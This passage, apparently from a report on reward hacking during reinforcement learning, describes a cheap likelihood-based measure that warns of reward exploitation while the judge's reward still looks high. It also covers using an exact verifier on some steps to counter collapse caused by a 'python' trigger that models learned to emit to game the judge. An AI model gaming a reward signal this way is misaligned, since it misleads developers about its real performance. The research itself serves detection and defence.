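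Some errors appear only during training, so a developer also needs an independent measure while it runs. Mahmoud and colleagues found one for rubrics that takes little compute. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled responses, and measured how likely the model would have been to write them without it. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point at which the stronger models' scores peaked. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no such warning.

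If an exact but expensive verifier exists, a developer can use it for some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, but they learned to give the right answer along with it.
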